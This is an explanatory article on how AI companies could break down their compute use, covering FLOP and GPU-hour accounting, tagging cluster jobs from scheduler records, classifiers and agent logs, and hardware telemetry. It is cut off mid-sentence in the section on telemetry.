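# Classifying AI compute use: tagging cluster jobs and agent logs while protecting privacy

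## What a compute breakdown measures and which categories it uses

A compute breakdown shows how much of an AI company's computing power goes to each of four uses: training new models, testing them, running finished models for customers, and running them for the company's own staff. To produce one, the company has to label everything its machines do. Some labels can come straight from records it already keeps. For others, a person or a program has to work out what a computation was for. Breakdowns matter more now that AI companies use their own models to do AI research, because a breakdown would measure part of that use.

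The machines are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. A company connects thousands of them into a computing cluster that its staff share. To run a program, a staff member submits a job, which consists of the program and a request for a certain number of processors for a certain length of time. Software called the scheduler queues the jobs, assigns processors to each one as they become free, and records who ran what.

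A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is computation that changes the weights, while inference runs the model without changing them. An evaluation is inference done to test the model, for instance on mathematics problems. A model can also work as an agent, using tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. The software that runs the agent records the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and their results in an agent log.

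A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Its performance on a category can be measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items it put in the category that belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging in the category that it found. Suppose 1,000 jobs include 50 evaluations, and a classifier tags 60 jobs as evaluations, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all jobs it got right, is 97%, but this overstates how well it identifies evaluations, because a program that never used that label would score 95%.

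### Metric 12

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and development (R&D). Metric 12 is the distribution of compute usage across seven categories, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The paper doesn't define the categories and gives only one example (coding and research agents, under internal inference), so the middle column below lists the usual meanings.

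| Category | Usual meaning | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The long first training run, on a very large body of text | Change weights |
| Mid-training | Further training on more selective data | Change weights |
| Post-training | Training on example answers, and reinforcement learning | Change weights and run models |
| Evaluation | Tests of a model's abilities and behaviour | Run models |
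| Experimentation | Trial runs to find out what works | Either |
| Internal inference | Models working for the company's own staff | Run models |
| External deployment | Service to customers | Run models |

Internal inference is the category to watch for signs that AI is automating research. If agents write code and analyse results that researchers used to handle themselves, their computation runs on the company's machines. A rise in the raw amount is weak evidence of automation, since a growing company uses more compute for everything. Chan and colleagues therefore compare internal inference with external deployment. If both double, company growth is enough to explain the rise, but if internal inference grows faster, automation becomes a more likely explanation.

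They admit that other factors also affect the compute shares. A breakthrough in efficiency lets a company do the same work with less compute. If engineers halve the compute a model needs per token while staff double the tokens they request, measured compute stays the same even though use has doubled. Market conditions and investor demands affect the split between internal and external inference. Companies also organise their research differently, so their compute shares may not be comparable.

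A further problem may be more serious: an automated researcher could use little compute compared with the experiments it launches. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading company that has handed much of its research to AI systems would use only 5–10% of its compute to run them. Experiments would take 35% and generating synthetic training data 20%. These figures are guesses about a company that did not exist at the time of the forecast, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Research could become heavily automated while internal inference remained a small share of compute, with most of the change appearing under "experimentation". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes comparing the compute used for experiments that humans designed and coded with the compute used for those that AI models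 designed and coded. It also proposes comparing inference spending on AI R&D with researchers' salaries. Neither comparison can be made from the seven categories, because "experimentation" doesn't record who came up with the experiment.

Chan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about feasibility. They expect that companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, and they point out that pre-training needs months of planning and dedicated hardware. They also rate the figures as highly sensitive, and note that public estimates based on dollar spending, such as Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, miss the fine detail. Companies still lack labels for how the compute is used. For Metric 12, Chan and colleagues list "Developing systems to classify compute use" as remaining work and suggest two classifiers. One would tag jobs submitted to a computing cluster, and the other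 would tag internal agent or chat logs in a similar way to Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising and grouping conversations.

Job records and agent logs are used together because one job can serve several purposes. For example, a company may keep a model running on a few hundred GPUs for its staff. The scheduler records this as one job, perhaps lasting weeks. In that time the model may handle requests from a researcher's coding agent, a script that runs evaluations and a program that produces training data. The job record doesn't separate these uses, but the agent logs might.

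Commercial software already assigns categories to jobs, though coarser ones. Run:ai, a platform for managing work on GPUs, uses categories to describe the "role or purpose" of a workload. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* lists the defaults as Build, Train and Deploy, with none specifically for evaluation or internal inference. The platform assigns these defaults by workload type, meaning the kind of software running, so two identical inference services, one for customers and one for staff, start in the same category. An administrator can change the category for a workload type, but the change applies to both services.

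### What a token costs

FLOP counts rest on a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. To process a token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters every time) multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. With these two operations per parameter, running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

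Training begins with the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much. For every matrix multiplication on the way forward it needs two on the way back: one to find the correction to that layer's weights, another to carry the error to the layer before. So training costs 2N + 4N = 6N per token. For D tokens:

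inference ≈ 2 × N × D FLOP

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to run on a million tokens and 6 × 10¹⁷ to train on them.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the hardware and software that run language models, keeps the factors 2 and 6 but counts only active parameters and excludes the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

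The other correction is for long texts. The model also compares each token with those before it, a step called attention, and the compute this takes grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because it stays small as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). In the pre-training run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, attention took roughly 2% of the total compute. But for a model of width 8,192, attention would take as much compute as everything else combined at about 98,000 tokens, or at half that length under the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, which has an attention term twice as large. Long agent sessions can reach these lengths, so the 2N rule is most likely to undercount internal inference, the category that Metric 12 is meant to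 track. The three-to-one ratio between training and inference still holds, because attention also takes about three times as much compute in training.

### FLOP and GPU-hours

A company's records are more likely to give GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours a job held them. A job that holds 32 GPUs for one hour uses 32 GPU-hours. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a computing cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models, calls this GPU-occupied time and counts it whether or not the GPUs did anything useful.

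Getting from there to FLOP takes one more number. European law has made the conversion a practical matter, since the EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret those duties. The European Commission's hardware-based method is a product of four terms:

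FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation here is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the work achieves, and it varies a lot. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56% on Nvidia's H100 chips. The pre-training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 21% on the newer B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The B300's peak is more than twice the H100's, but at 21% utilisation each B300 did about 470 trillion operations a second, less than the roughly 560 trillion each H100 did at 56%.

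"Utilisation" can mean the share of time in which chips were busy or the share of their peak arithmetic they achieved. *SAKURAONE* reports a median GPU utilisation of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines, which is almost certainly the share of time. High values are much easier to reach on that measure, so putting the figure into the Commission's formula would badly overstate the FLOP.

Utilisation also differs between kinds of work, which makes a breakdown harder to get right. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, which suggests that people outside a company know the figure poorly. They also warn that their results measure spending, not FLOP performed, because GPUs used for experiments sit idle between runs, during debugging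 and after failures.

Counting jobs would be worse than using either unit of compute. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) sorted the jobs on two computing clusters, Seren and Kalos. Pre-training made up 0.9% of the jobs on Seren and 69.5% of the GPU time; on Kalos the figures were 3.2% and 94.0%. A classifier could label 99% of the jobs on Seren correctly and still mislabel most of the compute if the jobs it got wrong were the pre-training runs.

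### Reinforcement learning, measured twice

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into three phases. In the rollout phase, the model generates its answers, typically on an inference engine such as vLLM, which is software built to run models quickly. In the "evaluation" phase, other models process those answers. One of them is a reference model, often an early copy of the model in training, which is used to keep the new version from drifting too far. In the update phase, the model's weights change. A classifier that relies on keywords could mislabel the "evaluation" phase, which is part of training and does not belong in the evaluation category in Metric 12.

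The FLOP are easy to count. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2N FLOP per token for generating an answer and 6N for the update, assuming the job generates each answer once and trains on it once. Generation is therefore 2N of 8N, or 25%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2N for a reference model, which raises the total to 10N and lowers generation's share to 20%. Generation and the reference model both run a model without changing its weights, and together they account for 4N of the 10N, or 40%.

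Now count the same work in GPU-hours. As an illustration, with round numbers and no particular company in mind, suppose that generation runs at 10% utilisation and the update at 40%, with no reference model. Processor time is proportional to FLOP divided by utilisation:

generation: 2N / 0.10 = 20N

update: 6N / 0.40 = 15N

Generation takes 20 parts in 35, or about 57%. Its share has more than doubled, even though the job performs the same operations. The share depends only on the ratio of the two utilisations. If the update's utilisation is r times that of generation, generation takes r/(r + 3) of the GPU-hours, which is 25% when r is 1, 57% when r is 4 and 91% when r is 30.

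Low utilisation during generation has two main causes. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Answers also differ greatly in length, so processors that finish early wait for the rest. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. In the traces behind *BatchGen* (2026), a final group of eight or fewer very long answers took 30–80% of generation time.

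Measurements of generation's share vary widely, and 57% is towards the lower end. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of training a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 processors. Generation took 49% of the time with ordinary answer lengths and 58% with answers lengthened to imitate extended reasoning. *BatchGen* reports 60–80%. *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. These are all shares of elapsed time, which equal shares of GPU-hours only if the job holds all its processors through every phase. A company that runs generation and updates on separate machines would have to add up the GPU-hours for each group.

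In *TIDE* (2026), idle and inefficient GPU time made up 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each reinforcement learning step. An idle processor performs no FLOP, so a breakdown in FLOP omits idle time. A breakdown in GPU-hours has to assign that time to an existing category or a new one.

### What a computation does and what it is for

The generation phase can correctly be called inference, because the model runs with fixed weights, or training, because the answers are used only to improve the model. Most of the trouble with categories comes from mixing different kinds of description. "Internal inference" refers to an operation and a user, "evaluation" to a purpose, and "pre-training" to a stage in making a product, so a single computation can fit several of these categories.

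Metric 12 has no category for generating synthetic data, so companies might classify the same work differently. For example, a company might have a model write a million worked solutions and later train another model on the best of them. Writing the solutions involves only inference, but one company might count it as post-training, another as experimentation, and a third, which had an internal agent write them, as internal inference.

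The European Commission settled this case by purpose. When a provider works out the cumulative training compute of a model that may pose systemic risk, it should generally count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even the samples the provider discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The provider need not count evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), or exploratory research whose only product is what people learned from it. For models without systemic risk, the same document defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which on a plain reading would exclude the same synthetic data.

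Its rule complicates automatic labelling. A synthetic data generation experiment counts if it succeeds, but need not count if it fails and the company discards the results. The two jobs can look identical when someone submits them, so a classifier that works from the submission can't determine the right label. A company that adopts such a rule has to be able to relabel jobs once it knows their outcome.

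Evaluations that run inside training jobs are also hard to classify. Engineers often pause a training job at intervals to test the model. That time is inference if classified by operation and evaluation if classified by purpose, but the scheduler records it as part of a training job. Other evaluations run as separate jobs. On the computing clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, these jobs typically needed fewer than 4 GPUs each, and staff submitted them in batches at low priority. Two companies that test their models equally often could report quite different evaluation shares because only one of them tests inside its training jobs.

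The least bad approach is probably to label every piece of computation with both its operation and its purpose, and to split a job wherever its phases differ. Hardware measurements mainly help identify the operation. To identify the purpose, a company needs job records, agent logs or an explanation from the person who ran the job. It also has to choose the unit it will label and write down its labelling rule before it builds any classifier, because precision and recall are meaningless unless people can tell which labels are correct.

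Using the illustrative figures above, suppose reinforcement learning takes 30% of a company's GPU-hours and generation takes 57% of those hours. A rule based on purpose assigns all 30 percentage points to post-training, while a rule based on operation moves about 17 of them to inference. If the company then counts all inference that customers did not request as "internal inference", that category grows by about 17 points. It would look as though AI systems had taken over much of the research, even though no researcher had handed any work to an agent.

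## Tagging cluster jobs from scheduler records

Once a company has written down its labelling rule, the scheduler's records are the obvious place to start applying it, because they cover every job on the computing cluster. But scheduling a job requires only the number of processors and how long to assign them, not the job's purpose. Most of the information about purpose in the records comes from names that staff chose for their own convenience.

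### From submission to stored tag

With Slurm, a scheduler that many research computing clusters use, a job usually starts as a short script. The first lines give the job's name, the account its usage counts against, the number of processors and a time limit, followed by the launch command. If the job runs in a container (a package that holds a program together with the software it depends on), the submission also names the container image. Slurm assigns the job a number and later records its start time, end time and final status, such as completed, cancelled or failed. If nobody chooses a name, Slurm uses the name of the script, so a job may be called "run.sh".

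A collection program then reads the finished jobs from the scheduler's database. Slurm's command for this is sacct, which *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) used to gather the job logs of Helios, a group of computing clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime. A tagging program infers each job's purpose and stores the tag. A separate table linked by job number is a safer place for tags than Slurm's comment field for administrators. The table can hold two tags for one job, a confidence score, and the version of the program that assigned them, and staff can relabel old jobs without changing the original records.

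In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) describe a working collector of this kind at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They harvested the records of 500,000 jobs to advise users on which GPUs to choose for running language models. On about 92% of the jobs, the administrators' comment field held utilisation statistics from the jobstats monitoring platform. To protect users, the harvester stores each username as a salted hash, a code computed from the name and an extra string (the salt). The same user always gets the same code, so an analyst can still group each user's jobs. The salt has to stay secret, because anyone who had it could hash every name on the staff list and match the results to the stored codes.

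Balamurugan and Bush could identify only 903 of the 500,000 jobs, about 0.2%, as running vLLM or similar software. The cluster may have run many more inference jobs whose records were uninformative. They concluded that the records show how a job used a GPU but not which model it ran. For privacy reasons, they chose not to read the job scripts, which might have identified the model.

### Asking the user, or the platform

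The simplest way to learn a job's purpose is to ask the person submitting it, who is the most likely to know. An administrator can add a purpose field and set the scheduler to reject jobs when the field is empty. Filling it in takes a few seconds per job, or almost no time when a program submits jobs in bulk with a tag that someone has set once.

In *SIREN*, a study of software identification on the European supercomputer LUMI, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) warn that the software modules a job loads are unreliable evidence of what it runs, partly because users copy and paste job scripts. A purpose field would have the same problem, since a researcher who turns an evaluation script into a training script can easily leave "evaluation" at the top.

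Staff may also have a reason to choose the wrong tag. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, pre-training jobs had reserved processors, while evaluation jobs waited longest. If the declared purpose decided a job's place in such a queue, staff would probably tag some evaluation jobs as pre-training. It seems wiser not to let the purpose field affect priority.

Users also can't declare what nobody knows yet, such as whether a run will end up in a released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the roughly 53,000 GPU-hours behind one released model. Continued pre-training took 66% of them, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) 32% and reinforcement learning 1.4%. The list leaves out tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. A company that added up lists like this one to break down its compute use would have good figures for its finished models but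 would record almost no compute as experimentation.

A platform can also assign the category itself, as Run:ai does with Build, Train and Deploy. This takes no effort from the user and very little from the administrator. Run:ai's own workload types are Workspaces, Training and Inference, which NVIDIA says match the stages of a model's life cycle. Run:ai also accepts general-purpose types, such as "Job" or "Pod", which could contain any kind of work.

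The type a user picks also affects how the platform schedules the work. By default, the platform won't interrupt a workspace once it has its processors, but it keeps the workspace within the project's quota. Training jobs can exceed the quota, but the platform may then interrupt them. A user whose training must not be interrupted therefore has a reason to run it inside a workspace, where it gets the workspace's category.

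Interactive sessions are hard to tag with either method. A researcher might open a notebook on eight GPUs, train a small model in the morning, test it in the afternoon and leave the session idle overnight. The scheduler records all of this as one job with a command like "jupyter". Even a careful user's declaration at the start of the session would be accurate for only part of it.

### Hand-written rules

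Rules need no cooperation from users. A typical rule tags any job with "eval" in its name as an evaluation. Rules run almost instantly and anyone can inspect them, but someone has to update them as naming habits and software change.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, applied a more elaborate rule to 51,338 jobs from the summer of 2020 at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. They were looking for repetitive training, such as a researcher launching the same program many times with different settings. A job counted if it met three conditions:

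- It requested one GPU and didn't ask for a particular machine.
- The same user submitted a batch of such jobs within 60 seconds.
- The job names in the batch had a similarity score of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.

The score depends on how many single-character edits it takes to turn one name into the other. For example, "resnet_lr0.01_seed1" and "resnet_lr0.01_seed2" differ by one edit in 19 characters, which gives a score of about 0.95.

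Repetitive single-GPU training took 46.2% of the 471,768 GPU-hours. Training spread over several GPUs took 24.0%, and isolated single-GPU training took 3.5%. The remaining 26.3% went to other or unidentified jobs. The team had no access to the jobs' code for security and intellectual property reasons, so they checked the result by interviewing 11 of the most active users. Seven said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive single-GPU training. This is decent evidence that the pattern was common, but the interviews didn't check the tags job by job, so they can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

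The rule's assumption that a single-GPU job is training is a worse problem for anyone who wants to reuse it. Suppose a script tests successive saved copies of a model on one GPU each, in jobs named "eval-7b-step1000", "eval-7b-step2000" and so on. Those names score about 0.94, so the rule would tag every job as training. That may have mattered little at an academic institute in 2020, but it would matter a great deal on a cluster where most jobs are evaluations.

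### What labelled traces contain

Kalos was such a cluster. It is one of two in the Acme trace, a set of Shanghai AI Laboratory records from March to August 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* sorted the jobs by the division that submitted them and by details such as the job name. The trace predates much of the reinforcement learning and agent use that a company would need to capture today. It also excludes the work of serving customers, which ran on a separate cluster.

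*SAKURAONE* reports newer figures, grouped only by job size, from a Japanese project that developed medical language models on 800 GPUs between December 2024 and March 2025. The table compares the two sets of figures. Its rows for "everything else" and for 5–16 machines show what remains after subtracting the published figures.

| Computing cluster | Group of jobs | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
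|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos, 2023 | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos, 2023 | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos, 2023 | Everything else | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Seren, 2023 | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Seren, 2023 | Everything else, including evaluation | 99.1% | 30.5% |
| SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | 5–16 machines | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | 1–4 machines | 86.4% | 4.6% |

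These figures are encouraging for anyone planning to check tags by hand. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, and roughly 640 of them were pre-training jobs, which used 94% of its GPU time. One person could have checked all 640 by doing three or four a day. Seren would have been harder to check because it had about 6,000 pre-training jobs, and other jobs used almost a third of its GPU time.

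The Acme labels also show how categories can be inconsistent. One category on Seren, multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), describes a type of model and includes some pre-training jobs, so Seren's 69.5% leaves out some pre-training. Another category, "Other", holds jobs the researchers couldn't classify. The same paper's failure analysis labels 96.3% of the Kalos tasks "inference", apparently meaning the jobs it labels evaluation elsewhere. A company that merged the two sets of labels without noticing this difference would overstate its inference and understate its testing.

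The researchers inferred the purpose of jobs on SAKURAONE from their size and date. Jobs on 17 or more machines were mainly continued pre-training, and a rise in mid-sized jobs from mid-February probably marked the move to fine-tuning. These inferences are plausible because the researchers knew the project, but the method would be a poor general rule, because a large reinforcement learning run or inference service can occupy just as many machines.

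Final status can also be misleading, because a tagging program that skipped every job not marked "completed" would miss most of the compute. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of SAKURAONE's GPU time, largely because staff set a generous limit on training steps and cancelled each run once it had converged or stopped being productive. In the Acme trace, completed jobs used only 20–30% of GPU resources.

### Programs, libraries and mixed jobs

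Better rules might use the program a job runs instead of the job's name. On LUMI, Jakobsche and colleagues collected data on 13,448 jobs from 12 volunteers. They matched file names and paths against known software names, which labelled all but one group of the programs that users had installed themselves. To identify the remaining group, they used fuzzy hashes, which are similar when two files are similar, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one character changes. The hashes matched ICON, software for climate and weather simulation, with a score of 100 out of 100. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) had proposed the same technique for sorting programs on supercomputers into known and unknown ones, partly to catch people mining cryptocurrency.

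The method suits scientific software better than AI work. A climate program has a recognisable executable file and does one kind of task. Most AI programs run in Python, so the executable's name identifies only the Python interpreter. Jakobsche and colleagues addressed this by listing the Python packages each process had imported and by fingerprinting the scripts, but their tool couldn't inspect processes inside containers, where AI jobs often run. Nearly 88% of the jobs in their sample came from one user and ran only standard system commands, such as those for creating and deleting files, so these jobs had no application to identify. The researchers report no overall accuracy.

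A job can be tagged wrongly even when the list of its packages is complete. *RL in the Wild* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with a setup that included the training library Verl and the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. A rule that tags every job containing vLLM as inference would put all of that training in the wrong category, so a check for Verl has to come before the check for vLLM.

Changing the order of the tagging rules doesn't help when one job does two kinds of work. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), training ran on two H100 GPUs. Some runs added a third GPU only to evaluate the model, while others were evaluated in separate one-GPU jobs. If the scheduler records a three-GPU run as one training job, a third of its GPU-hours are in the wrong category. The project also used a lot of compute on extra training launches with the same two-GPU setup as the reported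 runs, so the experiments can't be separated from the final runs by GPU count alone.

### Reading names and scripts

A text classifier learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Staff first label a few thousand past jobs by category. Software then turns each job's text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar texts getting similar lists, and a small model learns which lists go with which category. Running the classifier takes very little compute. Most of the effort goes into labelling, which staff have to repeat as projects and names change.

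Research on supercomputers mostly uses these techniques for tasks other than identifying a job's purpose. The survey *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) has categories for predicting jobs' running time and memory needs and for improving scheduling. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) used text embeddings with job data from two supercomputers. Its best model was off by an average of 88 minutes on Fugaku and 99 on Eagle, compared with 167 on each for a simple linear model. These errors in predicted running time can't be converted into an accuracy for identifying purpose.

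A language model can also read a job's code. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, a system in which an agent receives the job's launch command, launch configuration and source code location. The agent lists and opens files until it can fill in a form with the model's name, the type of task, the dataset and the number of training steps. SchedMate then looks for similar past jobs to estimate how long the new one will take.

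This takes little compute. The agent took about nine seconds per job on average with a 7-billion-parameter model. In a heavier test, with a 14-billion-parameter model and a project of over 40,000 lines of code, one GPU handled about 480 jobs an hour. Seren received 664,000 GPU jobs in six months, or about 150 an hour, so one of its 2,288 GPUs could have kept up on average. Bursts would hardly matter, since tags for a compute breakdown can be produced overnight. However, very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, failed at the task.

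It is still unclear how well such an agent would identify a job's purpose. 86% of SchedMate's running-time estimates had a relative error below 100%, compared with 28% for an earlier system that relied on details such as usernames and job names. That suggests the code contains useful information that the names lack. But the standard is loose, since an estimate of nearly two hours for a one-hour job would pass. The test also used a trace called Mars, which consists of 500 training jobs from a single codebase, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent could tell training from evaluation.

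Another part of SchedMate comes closest to a direct test. It uses the logs of failed jobs to classify whether the infrastructure was at fault. On 300 failed jobs, 75 of them infrastructure failures, the 7-billion-parameter model had 76% precision and 90% accuracy. Always answering "not infrastructure" would have given 75% accuracy. An older method based on embeddings had 50% precision. Classifying failures is a different task from classifying purposes, but these results are a reason to expect a purpose classifier to be useful while still making many mistakes.

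A proper test would need job scripts with trustworthy labels. *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026) uses a sample from an open database of 33,744 GitHub job specifications to test whether a language model agent can translate scripts from one scheduler to another. Someone could label part of that database by purpose. But public scripts are probably tidier than an AI company's, so the company would still have to test the classifier on its own jobs. The classifier would also need access to scripts that may name unreleased models, which is a good reason to run it on the company's own machines.

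### One job, tagged twice

Consider an invented job on a computing cluster that serves only the company's staff:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Job name | grid-r7 |
| Account | reasoning |
| Launch command | python main.py --config r7.yaml |
| Container image | verl-vllm:11 |
| GPUs | 24 |
| Duration | 10 hours |
| Final status | Cancelled |

The job, named "grid-r7", used 240 GPU-hours. The company has three tagging rules and applies the first that matches. A name containing "eval" means evaluation, a container image or command containing "vllm" means internal inference, and a request for 128 GPUs or more means pre-training. The job's name doesn't contain "eval", but its container image contains "vllm", so the company tags the job as internal inference. The tag's confidence is 0.60 because staff once checked 50 jobs that had matched this rule and found that 30 were internal inference.

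The tag is wrong. Putting a rule for "verl" ahead of the one for "vllm" would change it to post-training, which is closer to correct, but the information needed to choose the right tag is in the configuration file, which none of the rules use.

The language model classifier receives the same record, along with the launch script, the configuration file as it stood at submission, and the company's definitions of its categories. A copy from submission is needed because researchers often edit and reuse these files. The configuration file assigns 16 GPUs to reinforcement learning and 8 to testing the model every 50 steps. In a comment in the file, the researcher wrote, "compare three reward functions, throw away the checkpoints." The company's definitions count trial runs as experimentation and split a job when separate GPUs do separate work. The classifier therefore returns experimentation for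 16 GPUs and evaluation for 8, quotes the lines it relied on, and gives a confidence of 0.95.

The model generated that last number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may well be too high. Staff have already checked 200 jobs that the classifier tagged with a confidence above 0.9, and 164 of the tags were correct, so the company stores 0.82 instead. The table now has two entries for the job, 160 GPU-hours of experimentation and 80 of evaluation, each with a confidence of 0.82 and the lines from the configuration file that support the tag.

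## Recognising training and inference from hardware measurements

A configuration file shows what a researcher requested, and sometimes why, but not what the GPUs did. To find out, a company can use telemetry, the routine hardware readings (such as power draw, temperature and memory use) that operators collect mainly to find faults and wasted capacity. In controlled tests, software has used these readings to distinguish training from inference very reliably. Distinguishing an evaluation from a customer's request is much harder because the hardware does the same work for both.

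### Why training looks different

Inference needs only the forward pass. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates gradients (corrections to the weights), and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single GPU and found that the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. The update probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, with little arithmetic, so power dips while it runs.

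Training on many GPUs makes their power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. Each GPU typically works on a different share of the text, and before the next step they exchange gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. Power is high during the arithmetic and lower during the exchange. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such cycle, because serving software adds and removes requests at every step and the amount of work keeps changing. The paper tests its detector only on simulated power data. It also notes that the detector picks up a regular schedule, so any other program with a similar cycle would trigger it.

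Inference can also draw high power, so high power alone isn't a sign of training. *Minos* (2026), a study of how programs use power on GPUs, includes a test of an AMD chip running inference on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The chip's power spiked above its rated limit throughout the run.

### The roofline model

A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic with them, and either step can hold up the work. The roofline model shows which one does. It relies on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the GPU performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

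highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP per second) and (bytes per second × FLOP per byte)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line to a point called the ridge, then goes flat, like a roof. Work is memory-bound to the left of the ridge and compute-bound to the right.

Take a chip, with round numbers, that can perform 900 trillion operations and move 3 trillion bytes a second. Its ridge is at 900/3 = 300 FLOP per byte. When a model writes one token for one user, each parameter takes two bytes of memory and two operations. The intensity is 1, so the chip can't exceed 3 trillion operations a second, a third of one per cent of its peak. Writing for 50 users at once raises the intensity to about 50, because the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it 50 times, but the work is still memory-bound. Reading a 2,000-token prompt uses each parameter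 2,000 times per fetch, which is far past the ridge. Training usually processes thousands of tokens together as well, so most of its arithmetic is also compute-bound. (These figures ignore the memory traffic for attention.)

The roofline model can therefore distinguish training from writing text, but not from reading it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 (35%) had arithmetic intensities in the range of training. With small GPT-2 models, reading a prompt had almost exactly the same intensity as training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often non-training work overlaps with training on a real computing cluster. Still, a coding agent that reads long files and writes short edits could spend much of its compute in this range.

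Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues applied the roofline model to 75,703 jobs that ran on the American supercomputer Perlmutter in March 2025 (*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, 2025). They labelled readings taken every ten seconds as compute-bound or memory-bound, then gave each job its most common label. They found that 81% of the jobs were memory-bound. Perlmutter mostly runs scientific programs, so this figure should not be read as the share of jobs running inference. About 44% of the jobs used only the chip's units for 64-bit arithmetic, which language models rarely need.

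One step of their method, estimating how much arithmetic a chip achieved, is more useful for a compute breakdown. They multiplied the chip's peak speed by the fraction of cycles in which its arithmetic units were active. A company could use the same estimate for the utilisation term in the European Commission's formula instead of having to guess it. The "GPU utilisation" shown by monitoring tools is not a suitable substitute, because *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports that it usually measures only the share of time the GPU was busy.

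### From nine readings to a probability

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) published monitoring logs from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then released a labelled set of 3,430 jobs covering 26 types of neural network. One classifier, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests. It identified the right type up to 93% of the time from 60 seconds of seven GPU readings. Its accuracy was only 82% when those readings came from the start of a job, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the dataset can't be used to test whether telemetry separates training from inference.

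Rahman and Tajdari tested exactly that. Their classifier works in four steps:

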